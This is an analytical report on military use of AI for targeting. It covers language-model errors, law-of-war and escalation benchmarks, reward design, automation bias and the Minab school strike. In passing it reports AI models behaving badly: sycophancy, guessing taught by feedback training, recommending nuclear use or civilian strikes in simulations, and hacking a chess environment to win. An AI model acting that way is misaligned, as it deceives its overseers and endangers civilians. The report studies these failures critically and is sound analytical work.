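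Later training can make the problem worse. Developers often show human reviewers two answers to the same question and train the model toward the one the reviewers prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Kuntz cites a study in which this method increased the number of wrong answers. Reviewers disliked "I don't know," so the model gave that reply less often and guessed more. A hypothetical model might give 60 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 admissions of ignorance before this training, and 70, 25 and 5 after it. It would get more questions right, but the share of wrong answers among those it offers would rise from 14 to 26 percent.

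The random draw also means that the same question can produce different answers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios about nuclear policy to eight models in many variants and asked every question five times. On questions about how far to escalate a crisis, all five answers agreed 43 percent of the time, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. This is a strict measure of consistency, because even a model that picks the same option nine times out of ten will give five identical answers only 59 percent of the time. The more worrying result is that for 24 percent of the questions a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

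Developers can reduce this variation by lowering a setting called temperature, a number that divides the scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. At a low temperature, the model almost always picks the highest-scoring token. Its answers become more consistent, but if its most likely answer is false, it gives that false answer more often. In the nuclear test, Gemini was the most consistent model in a crisis, and it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

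Reviewers may also prefer answers that agree with them, and then the training teaches the model to agree. This tendency, called sycophancy, is a hazard in targeting because an analyst may ask a model to confirm that a compound is a command post instead of asking what the compound is. Military tests have provided little evidence about it so far. Because Jensen and colleagues included an official's opinion in every question on arms control and on whether a state should build nuclear weapons, their results can't show whether the models followed it. They did measure the effect of alarming language. When they added that the state's survival was at stake and raised the idea of a strategic nuclear strike, three of the eight models chose nuclear options 4 to 8 percentage points more often.

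### Tests on the law of war

Errors of this kind matter most if they lead a model to recommend an unlawful attack. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested whether models would do this in simulated air wars among six fictional countries, with one language model playing all six in each run. In each of 14 turns, every country chose three actions from a list of 30, and another program summarized the consequences for the next turn. The actions ranged from diplomatic messages to strikes on 15 kinds of target: five military, five civilian and five dual-use (used by both civilians and armed forces, such as bridges and power plants). Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times with each of three models, with the runs split equally among the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

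Two of the measures count strikes on civilian and dual-use targets, and the others estimate the harm. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, averaged from three real events of the past decade. These numbers range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area, with 210 for a hospital. He then calculated the average for the strikes a model chose and the highest figure in each run.

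| Model | Civilian targets struck per run | Runs with at least one such strike | Dual-use targets struck per run | Expected deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | Expected deaths per strike, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one-third | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | about one-sixth | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

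The civilian targets had names such as "refugee camp" and "civilian hospital," so the models did not mistake them for something else. The models rarely chose them, though, whereas random picks from the list would have hit roughly 42 civilian targets in each run of about 250 actions. The strikes also came in clusters, perhaps because each country's agent saw what the others had just done. All three models averaged around five civilian targets per affected run. A planner who tried Gemini a few times might therefore miss the problem.

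The dual-use strikes are harder to judge, since attacking a bridge or a power plant can be lawful if it is a military objective and the expected civilian harm is not excessive. The harm figures also omit civilians near military targets, although the expected harm to them often determines whether an attack is proportionate. Half of the listed actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and no human players were given the same list. Drinkall therefore presents the results only as a comparison between models. LLaMA was more likely than GPT-4o or Gemini to strike a civilian target at some point in a run, and it accepted more expected deaths per strike than GPT-4o did. The differences between GPT-4o and Gemini were not statistically clear. The region made little difference to the number of strikes on civilian targets.

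Newer models do better on a harder test but still make errors. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places disguised. The scenarios include dilemmas such as human shields and military objectives next to protected buildings. Military lawyers turned the legal rules into checklists, and three language models used them to grade each recommended course of action. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92 percent of the legal tests, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85 percent. Three large open-weight models scored between 76 and 82 percent. Disproportionate force made up 38 percent of all violations and attacks on protected sites 27 percent.

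Claude, GPT and DeepSeek served as judges and were also among the models tested, which weakens the grading. A majority vote limits the effect of one biased judge, but it can't correct a legal mistake that the judges share. Li and colleagues also found that models that named the relevant legal constraints more often also obeyed them more often. They conclude that most violations come from overlooking a constraint, which is plausible, but stronger models may simply be better at both naming constraints and obeying them.

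Three small models that can run on a laptop did far worse, complying in 31 to 38.5 percent of the tests. Some of their plans sent strikes directly at hospitals without mentioning the hospitals' protected status. Armed forces have a reason to want such models, because a unit whose communications are jammed can't reach a data center. To fit a model on a small device, engineers often store each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantization. Going from 16 bits to 4 cut the compliance rate of Llama-3.2-3B from 31 to 7.5 percent, and the rates of the other two models fell by more than half. A legal test of the full model would therefore be a poor guide to how the compressed version that a unit carries behaves.

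GPT-5.4 Pro refused to answer 18 percent of the scenarios, but refusal was not a reliable sign of careful legal judgment. The three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused the comparably violent scenarios set in the former Soviet Union.

A model that knows the rules may still fail to apply them. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested about twenty models with 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, US rules on the use of force and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 percent. GPT-4o tied for the top score, but it struck civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. One question describes an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians for a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer says that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the force takes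 feasible precautions. A model can choose that answer without deciding, as a commander must, whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

### Escalation in war games

Other researchers have studied how readily language models escalate conflicts. In an early study from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as the leaders of invented countries. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). In another early study from 2024, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Those models are now obsolete, but later ones still tend to escalate.

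In Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and only once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

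Escalation was much more common in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. However, *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Across four models, 65 percent of ordinary games ended in war, compared with all of the games in which the players knew that there would be exactly ten rounds. Game theory offers an explanation. In the last round, players have no future cooperation to protect, so attacking becomes more attractive, and players who foresee this have less reason to hold back earlier. Military plans contain many deadlines, so the pattern may be a more useful warning than the overall rate of escalation.

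Results depend heavily on how researchers pose the problem. Jensen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, but with single questions instead of a running game, and every model they tested chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of answers. Part of the contrast arises because a game offers many chances to use them, but a game also has an opponent who retaliates. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 percent when they advised the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the two states' real doctrines. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland, and all eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, became more escalatory after prompts that primed them with coercion.

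People also escalate in crisis exercises. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the same briefings and options as groups of students, and both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The models matched the students' choices 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round, but only 16 to 33 percent in the second. Students may not choose as military commanders would, and the models' different choices were not necessarily worse. Still, a developer who compared a model with people only at the start of a crisis would overestimate how closely its choices match theirs later.

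Whether a response escalates a conflict does not determine whether it complies with the law of war. The studies are relevant to targeting in a more limited way, because they show that a model's recommendation can depend on a deadline, an alarming sentence or chance. A planner who asks only once may not realize that the next answer would have been different.

### Kuntz's advice and the dispute over Claude

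In June 2025 Kuntz advised the Pentagon to keep generative AI, the family that includes language models, out of sensitive uses until developers had made significant progress in reducing its random errors. She expected commercial companies to make that progress and thought the ban could eventually end. Until then, intelligence analysts could use the technology if they understood that it makes mistakes.

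Her main example of a sensitive use was a network that identifies targets, allocates weapons to them and fires. Less than a year later, US forces in the Iran campaign reportedly used Claude within Maven to identify priority targets and help select munitions, tasks that resemble the first two stages of her network. She accepts algorithms that propose candidates for human review without severe time pressure, so whether the reported use went against her advice depends on how people handled the output. An unhurried review of each suggestion seems unlikely at the pace of that campaign.

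The Pentagon and Anthropic argued over who decides what a model may do. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026), Anthropic was willing to let Claude help the United States fight wars, but not spy on Americans en masse or kill without human involvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of autonomous weapons that would choose whom to kill. The Pentagon demanded to be allowed to use Claude for any lawful purpose. *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports the Pentagon's view that the armed forces need the most capable AI, without guardrails, to stay ahead of competitors.

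After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the dispute went to court. In late August 2026, federal judge Rita Lin found the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless," according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A separate, narrower case was still pending before the federal appeals court in Washington (Fortune, *Judge*, 2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting of Anthropic from military contracts (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

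Neither side's rule about permitted uses settles how reliable a model has to be. A use can be lawful in principle even if a particular model makes too many mistakes for it. Anthropic's condition keeps a person in the decision to kill, but that person may rely on a false summary from the model. The condition also allowed the target ranking reported in Iran, although Kuntz's advice would probably have ruled it out at that speed.

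### Goals that leave something out

Reinforcement learning is a method of training by trial and error. A program takes actions, usually in a simulation, and receives a number called a reward after each one. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, to make the expected total as large as possible:

expected value of (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action and T is the number of actions. The method suits chess, where the rules are complete and winning is the only aim. Kuntz considers it the type of algorithm most likely to be used in military systems. But war has no complete set of rules, so designers must decide what earns a reward, and anything they leave out does not count towards it.

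Suppose designers give a system one point for each missile launcher it destroys. One plan destroys ten launchers and harms no civilians. Another destroys eleven and kills 30 civilians. The system correctly calculates that the second plan scores higher, and picks it. The designers could subtract a penalty for each expected civilian death, but the system would still pick the second plan if the penalty were less than one-thirtieth of a point. Any penalty sets a fixed exchange rate between launchers and lives, whereas proportionality depends on circumstances and has no formula. The penalty also covers only civilians the sensors detect.

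Even careful people can give a system incomplete instructions, because they leave out what seems obvious. CSIS gives the example of a passenger who tells a driverless car to reach the airport in time for a flight and doesn't think to add that it must not drive recklessly. Kuntz warns especially against goals as general as killing members of the opposing military, which could lead a system to designate cars, houses or people with certain characteristics as targets.

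These examples are hypothetical, but similar behavior has occurred in experiments. Kuntz cites a study in which language models had to beat a much stronger chess program. They often hacked the game environment instead, and the more capable models did so more often. A better algorithm can therefore make an incomplete goal more dangerous, because it finds more ways to score that the designers never considered. Training language models on human feedback creates the same problem, since it rewards answers that reviewers like, which are not necessarily true. CSIS expects misaligned goals to become a wider problem as companies turn these models into agents that carry out tasks.

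Kuntz proposes two ways to limit the damage. The first is to make the system ask a human for direction at significant and regular points. She takes the idea from research on programs that treat their goal as uncertain and therefore seek clarification. In the launcher example, the system might have to stop before each new group of targets, giving an officer a chance to notice the 30 civilians.

Asking again takes time, however, and speed is Kuntz's main reason for opposing human control over every target. Fewer stops save time but let a bad plan go further between them. At each stop, the officer can correct only what the display shows. The stops also require a working radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. If a drone continues its attack after losing contact, it loses this safeguard just when conditions have changed, so designers need to decide in advance whether it should carry on or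 break off.

The other limit restricts the area in which a system may select targets, how long it may operate and other features of the engagement. The ICRC wants similar restrictions on autonomous weapons. These restrictions cap the harm a bad goal can do, though they don't correct the goal. A system that may attack vehicles in an empty valley for 20 minutes has less opportunity to go wrong than one that may attack them across a province for a week. The limit works only while the valley stays empty. If refugees enter after ten minutes, the system is still within its bounds, and the force still has to call off an attack that has become unlawful.

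### When one algorithm feeds another

Military systems rarely rely on one model. The harm from model errors depends on how the models connect and whether they tend to fail in the same cases.

In a chain of algorithms, each step uses the result of the one before. If a detector, a classifier and a program that calculates the target's position are each right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, all three are right in about 73 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Testing each part separately can therefore miss how much less reliable the whole chain is.

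A second check is supposed to work the other way, by catching what the first one missed. Suppose two checks each miss 10 percent of wrong targets. If their misses are independent, both overlook the same wrong target in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of cases. If both miss exactly the same targets, because they share a source of error, the figure is 10 percent and the second check has added nothing. Most real pairs lie in between:

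share missed by both = p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

Here p is the share of wrong targets that each check misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. If p is 10 percent and ρ is 0.5, both checks miss 5.5 percent of wrong targets, compared with 1 percent if the checks were independent.

Errors are likely to be correlated between two models trained on the same photographs, or between an analyst and an algorithm that consult the same out-of-date database. Asking a language model to review its own answer may catch an error caused by randomness in generating the answer, but not a false claim that the model would repeat every time.

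Kuntz describes a similar effect for measurement errors, which partly cancel out when one estimate is too high and another too low. For example, if four steps each add a typical error of 5 meters to a target's position and the errors are independent, the typical total is about 10 meters, because such errors grow with the square root of the number of steps. If all four errors are in the same direction, the total is 20 meters, which may be enough to place the target in the house next door.

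Her fullest example extends the village search, in which image classifiers learned to mark suspect objects from labels soldiers made in the villages where guerrillas were strongest. In the extended version, several such classifiers feed a planning algorithm, trained by reinforcement learning, that picks the best route for a patrol.

Suppose that guerrillas owned half of the objects in the first villages but own only 5 percent in the new one. In the new village, the patrol's cameras find 30 ambiguous objects of a kind twice as common among guerrilla equipment as among ordinary household goods. The odds that such an object belonged to guerrillas were 2 to 1, or 67 percent, in the first villages, but are 2 to 19, or just under 10 percent, in the new one. Because the classifiers still apply the old odds, the planner counts about 20 guerrilla objects when there are about three.

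The planner then works correctly, but from the wrong numbers. It treats a mostly peaceful village as hostile and sends the patrol to search homes with weapons ready, which Kuntz warns could be lethal. Using several classifiers does not prevent this error, because they all learned from the same soldiers' labels and exaggerate the danger.

Information from the village could expose the mistake, but more calculation inside the system would not. Kuntz wants small-unit leaders to have tools for judging whether an algorithm fits the conditions they face. If the first ten flagged objects are harmless, a patrol leader has good reason to doubt the other 20, provided someone has explained that the warnings are based on what soldiers found in other villages.

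## Operators who trust the machine too much or too little

A decision-support system leaves the final decision to a person, who is supposed to catch its mistakes. This works only if the person doubts the system's advice when it is wrong. Operators sometimes accept wrong advice and sometimes reject correct advice, and training that reduces one error doesn't necessarily reduce the other.

### Four errors in using advice

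Suppose software flags a clinic as an enemy command post. An operator with automation bias accepts the label without checking it properly and approves a strike. Psychologists call this an error of commission. Automation bias also causes errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, the operator might overlook an ambulance in the courtyard because the software drew no box around it.

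Time pressure and workload strengthen this bias. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a fighter pilot who has to supervise armed drones while flying. If a drone's software quickly offers a list of targets, the pilot may not notice that one of them is a civilian aircraft. Checking is also harder when an operator can't see why the software flagged the compound. Human Rights Watch points to non-technical causes too: a supplier may keep its methods secret, or nobody may have documented the system or trained its users.

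A long run of correct outputs also makes people less watchful, so they can end up supervising a more accurate system less carefully. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more of these errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting advice that deserved trust. Civilians can die if the software correctly identifies the clinic and the operator overrules it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) summarizes earlier research suggesting that people become more distrustful after seeing a system fail, even if it is usually reliable. People who are very confident in their own ability also tend to dismiss a machine's advice.

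Confirmation bias can look like too much trust in the machine or too little. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, lists it separately from automation bias. An operator who already suspects that a compound is a command post approves the software's flag at once, but would ask for more evidence if the software labeled the compound a clinic. A general warning against trusting machines would not help this operator, who trusts the software only when its output matches what they already believe. Ambiguous evidence makes the bias stronger because it leaves more room for the operator's expectations to shape the judgment.

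People are prone to confirmation bias even without software. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Ranger platoon leader, recalls a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized fire on what turned out to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The intercepts may have shaped what the snipers and gunners thought they saw, so the three reports were perhaps less independent than they seemed. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions between the sources.

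The fourth error builds up over time. Developers retrain a model on recommendations that operators wrongly accepted, and the next version repeats the mistakes. People can also learn errors from the machine. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which participants classified images with help from a biased AI, then kept making its errors after the help ended and extended them to ambiguous images. This feedback loop is strongest where nobody finds out what the targets really were. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that operators who keep deferring to a system may lose the skill to judge a case without it.

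### What experiments have measured

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile. They had seven or ten seconds per picture, and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer.

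People switched their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. This understates how persuasive the advice was, because people whose answer it matched had no reason to switch. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those with some background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that they recognize its limits as they learn more. The differences are modest, though, and the rates measure reliance on AI rather than error, because they count switches to right and wrong answers alike.

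In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier study who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They compared errors only in the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8 percent chance of following it and the civilians an 18 percent chance, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

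The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include participants who had already given the right answer and kept it. It appears to be a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct in only about half of those, so the figure would mean that people rejected correct advice about nine times out of ten.

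People are much easier to sway when they can't check the answer. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 people in person and 423 online. Participants saw a rapid series of eight images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians, and then had to recall the mark on one of them. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Accuracy fell from 72 percent before the advice to 54 percent after the robot disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65 to 41 percent in the second.

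When the robot agreed with participants by chance, they took it as confirmation. They almost always kept their answer, and their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

Participants with a hazy memory had some reason to give way to a robot that seemed competent. The robot told them it could make mistakes, but nobody told them that its answers were random or whether their own had been right. The experiment shows what can happen when people don't know a system's error rate, the gap in knowledge that Kuntz criticized at the Pentagon.

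Kuntz also cites a study of a robot that led people out of a building in a mock emergency. In the best-known experiment of this kind, which Robinette and colleagues published in 2016, all 26 participants followed the robot, although half had seen it guide people badly minutes earlier. This seems to conflict with the finding that people lose trust in a machine after it fails. Perhaps the participants still followed the robot because they were afraid and had little time.

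Horowitz and Kahn expected ordinary people to identify aircraft much as low-ranking military personnel would. But West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as comparable civilians, which counts against that assumption. West Point teaches cadets about AI, which may explain the difference, but the cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, when chatbots had become familiar. The cadets were volunteers and had not yet served as officers.

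None of these samples consisted of working targeting crews. Lay studies can show which conditions make people defer, such as a task they can't check, but their percentages shouldn't be applied to a headquarters. Crews have training, colleagues and legal responsibility, which might make them more careful. They also work long shifts with a system that may be right for weeks. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it could not reproduce habituation to such a system, and it didn't measure errors of omission.

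### Patriot and Vincennes

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for that category were very broad, and the jet's friendly identification signal was probably not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

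A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also examined Patriot's performance. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the task force counted nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have had to counter in the first 30 days, compared with 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the software mistook one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms, more than four for every real attack. A crew that had learned to expect missile attacks would then be wrong to trust most of its alarms.

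Watching an automatic system for long periods makes a sudden decision harder. Breaking Defense reported that, after the shootings, Major General Michael Vane of the US Army described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic." During that minute, the crew has to understand a situation that the computer has been handling.

Armed forces can build a bias toward the machine or the human into their procedures. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's CSET, contrasts the Army's approach to Patriot, which favored the system, with the Navy's approach to its Aegis ship-defense system, which favored the human. But human judgment had already failed on an Aegis ship in 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified an airliner, but the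 crew, under extreme stress, rejected what it showed.

*Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Vincennes and Patriot cases to argue that poor communication between armed forces and software developers contributes to such accidents, and disputes that operators are mainly at fault. In another Patriot failure, the computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew this and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the system for so long without restarting it. A crew trained to be skeptical of the system would still not have known about that fault.

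### Human review in Gaza

Public accounts differ on how Israeli officers reviewed targets in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published interviews with intelligence officers who had used Lavender, which scores people as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. According to the magazine, officers knew that about one in ten of the system's identifications was wrong.

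The Israeli army denied using AI to identify people as terrorists. In a statement to the Guardian, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal requirements.

Kahn and colleagues think the reports that reviews lasted seconds were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they suggest that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If so, the policy is mainly at fault, since an operator can follow a rule to accept weak evidence without being biased. Human Rights Watch studied four Israeli digital tools used in Gaza and says they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. A longer review would not have helped much if analysts had only the same data to consult.

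Both accounts could be accurate, because Israel's statement describes what analysts are required to do, while the officers described what they did. Records of how long reviews took and how many recommendations analysts rejected would help show how carefully they checked in practice, but Israel has not published them.

### What would make review better

Suppose that 10 percent of a system's recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch 70 percent of those errors. The errors they miss make up 3 percent of all recommendations. If haste cuts the catch rate to 20 percent, that share rises to 8 percent. The table also shows what happens if two people must both approve.

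| Review of 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong | Errors approved |
|---|---|
| One careful reviewer, who catches 70 percent | 30 |
| One hurried reviewer, who catches 20 percent | 80 |
| Two careful reviewers whose misses are independent | 9 |
| Two careful reviewers whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 | about 20 |
| Two hurried reviewers whose misses are independent | 64 |

Two hurried reviewers let through more than twice as many errors as one careful reviewer, so a force short of staff may do better to give one reviewer more time. A second reviewer helps most if they use different evidence and don't know the first reviewer's verdict.

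Poor review can also make a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose reviewers approve all 900 correct recommendations. The careful reviewer then approves 930 of the 1,000 recommendations in total, and the hurried one 980. A commander who treats the hurried reviewer's approval rate as a measure of accuracy would conclude that the system is right 98 percent of the time, when the true figure is 90 percent. If developers then train the next model on the targets the hurried reviewer approved, about 8 percent of the labels will be false, compared with about 3 percent after careful review.

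More accurate software might not reduce the number of errors that reviewers miss. If the error rate falls from 10 to 5 percent, but reviewers come to trust the system and catch only 30 percent of errors instead of 70, the share of outputs with an uncaught error rises from 3 to 3.5 percent. These figures are invented, but the effect of constant accuracy in earlier experiments suggests the risk is real.

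Training probably helps, though the West Point comparison can't prove it. The content of the training matters, since the Patriot crew was trained to trust its system. Operators need to know which errors a system tends to make and in what conditions. They also need practice at overruling it, and at deferring to it when their own judgment is worse. A course that only warned about automation bias might lead them to reject good advice.

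Showing operators how uncertain a system is seems to help those who know how to use the information. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when told that it was still being tested. The information made almost no difference to comparable civilians, whose rates were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. A display can also mislead operators if the number is wrong. The Air Force program that was right about a quarter of the time reported 90 percent confidence, and showing operators that figure would have encouraged them to trust the program.

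Another way to reduce overtrust is to make operators think before they see the machine's advice. Holbrook and colleagues mention an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. They suggest a compulsory pause before the recommendation appears, or showing it only when the operator asks. But participants in their own study had to give an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. A pause seems unlikely to achieve much unless the operator can use it to look at other evidence. Still, those participants first formed an opinion of their own, which operators have less chance to do when software puts a labeled box on the image from the start.

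### What a human approval is worth

In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI could cut processes that had taken hours or days to seconds (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). In that statement he did not say how much time people would have to make those decisions.

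Witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16, 2026, warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses. Three came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, and the others were a researcher in military ethics and the director of the Institute for Innovative Governance. None represented the Pentagon, so the hearing did not test the critics' view against the armed forces' own account of how they review targets.

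A bipartisan bill from July 2026, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, would require human approval for intentionally lethal attacks. For five years, it would also require a non-AI source to verify any AI-generated target (Axios, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, 2026). The second requirement may be more useful than the first, because separate evidence can help the reviewer discover an error. It would still fail if the other source was an out-of-date database, a possible cause of the strike on the school in Minab.

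Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, doesn't cover decision-support systems. The House Armed Services Committee's defense bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate committee's version stresses human judgment and responsibility but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

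The July bill exempts missile defense, where a person may have only seconds to act. Careful approval in advance could provide better human control there than hurried approval at the moment of firing. Officers with weeks to prepare can test how the software classifies different aircraft, consult lawyers, and decide where and when it may fire, while an operator with ten seconds can do little more than accept or reject what the screen shows. In proposing checks before purchase, ARI similarly argues that the conditions for human oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service.

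The Tornado shooting shows the danger of making these decisions in advance. Someone had approved the broad criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile well before the war, presumably with time to think, but the criteria were unsuitable for a sky full of friendly aircraft. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as high altitudes and the open ocean, but not in close ground combat. Iraq's airspace in 2003 might also have seemed uncluttered. People deciding in advance also can't account for civilians who arrive later. Advance decisions therefore work best when they cover narrow conditions and someone can still stop the attack if those conditions change.

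Many attacks allow for a review somewhere between approval in advance and approval in seconds. Reviewing each of the 2,000 targets that US forces struck in the first 96 hours in Iran for half an hour would have taken 1,000 working hours. About 21 people on 12-hour shifts could have done that in the same four days. They would have needed the right expertise and access to separate intelligence, and some targets would have moved in the meantime. But hurried reviews of buildings and other fixed sites are partly the result of how many reviewers the military chooses to assign.

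Approval also establishes who is responsible. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name an accountable person for every attack in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision to fire had been his, but he had at least been able to question his snipers. An operator who gets a few seconds and no access to the evidence has much less control over the result, and blaming the operator could protect the commanders who set the pace.

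## The strike on the Minab school

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US campaign in Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab during morning lessons. More than 150 people died, most of them children. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. US target records apparently still showed the school as part of a neighboring military base. Former officials and critics disagree about whether AI also contributed. The Pentagon has kept its inquiry secret.

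### How the school became a target

The school stood next to the Sayyid al-Shuhada compound, a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a military force separate from Iran's regular army. Residents say the school building once belonged to the military. Satellite images described in the encyclopedia article *2026 Minab school attack* show it inside the compound's wall in 2013. By September 2016, a new wall separated it from the base, and the school had three entrances of its own, none with a military checkpoint. A week after the strike, Human Rights Watch (2026) published a map that marks the school and the base separately, and verified 14 videos and photographs from the aftermath.

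The new wall was therefore visible from space for more than nine years before the attack. A wall alone doesn't prove that a building has become a school, since it could separate two military units. But Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

The Pentagon's internal inquiry found a series of failures, including old information that still classified the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, according to Khaama Press' *تحقیقات پنتاگون درباره حمله به مکتب میناب ایران* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster PressTV, attributes the same findings to officials involved in the inquiry. The finding is plausible and fits the satellite images, but it rests on unnamed officials.

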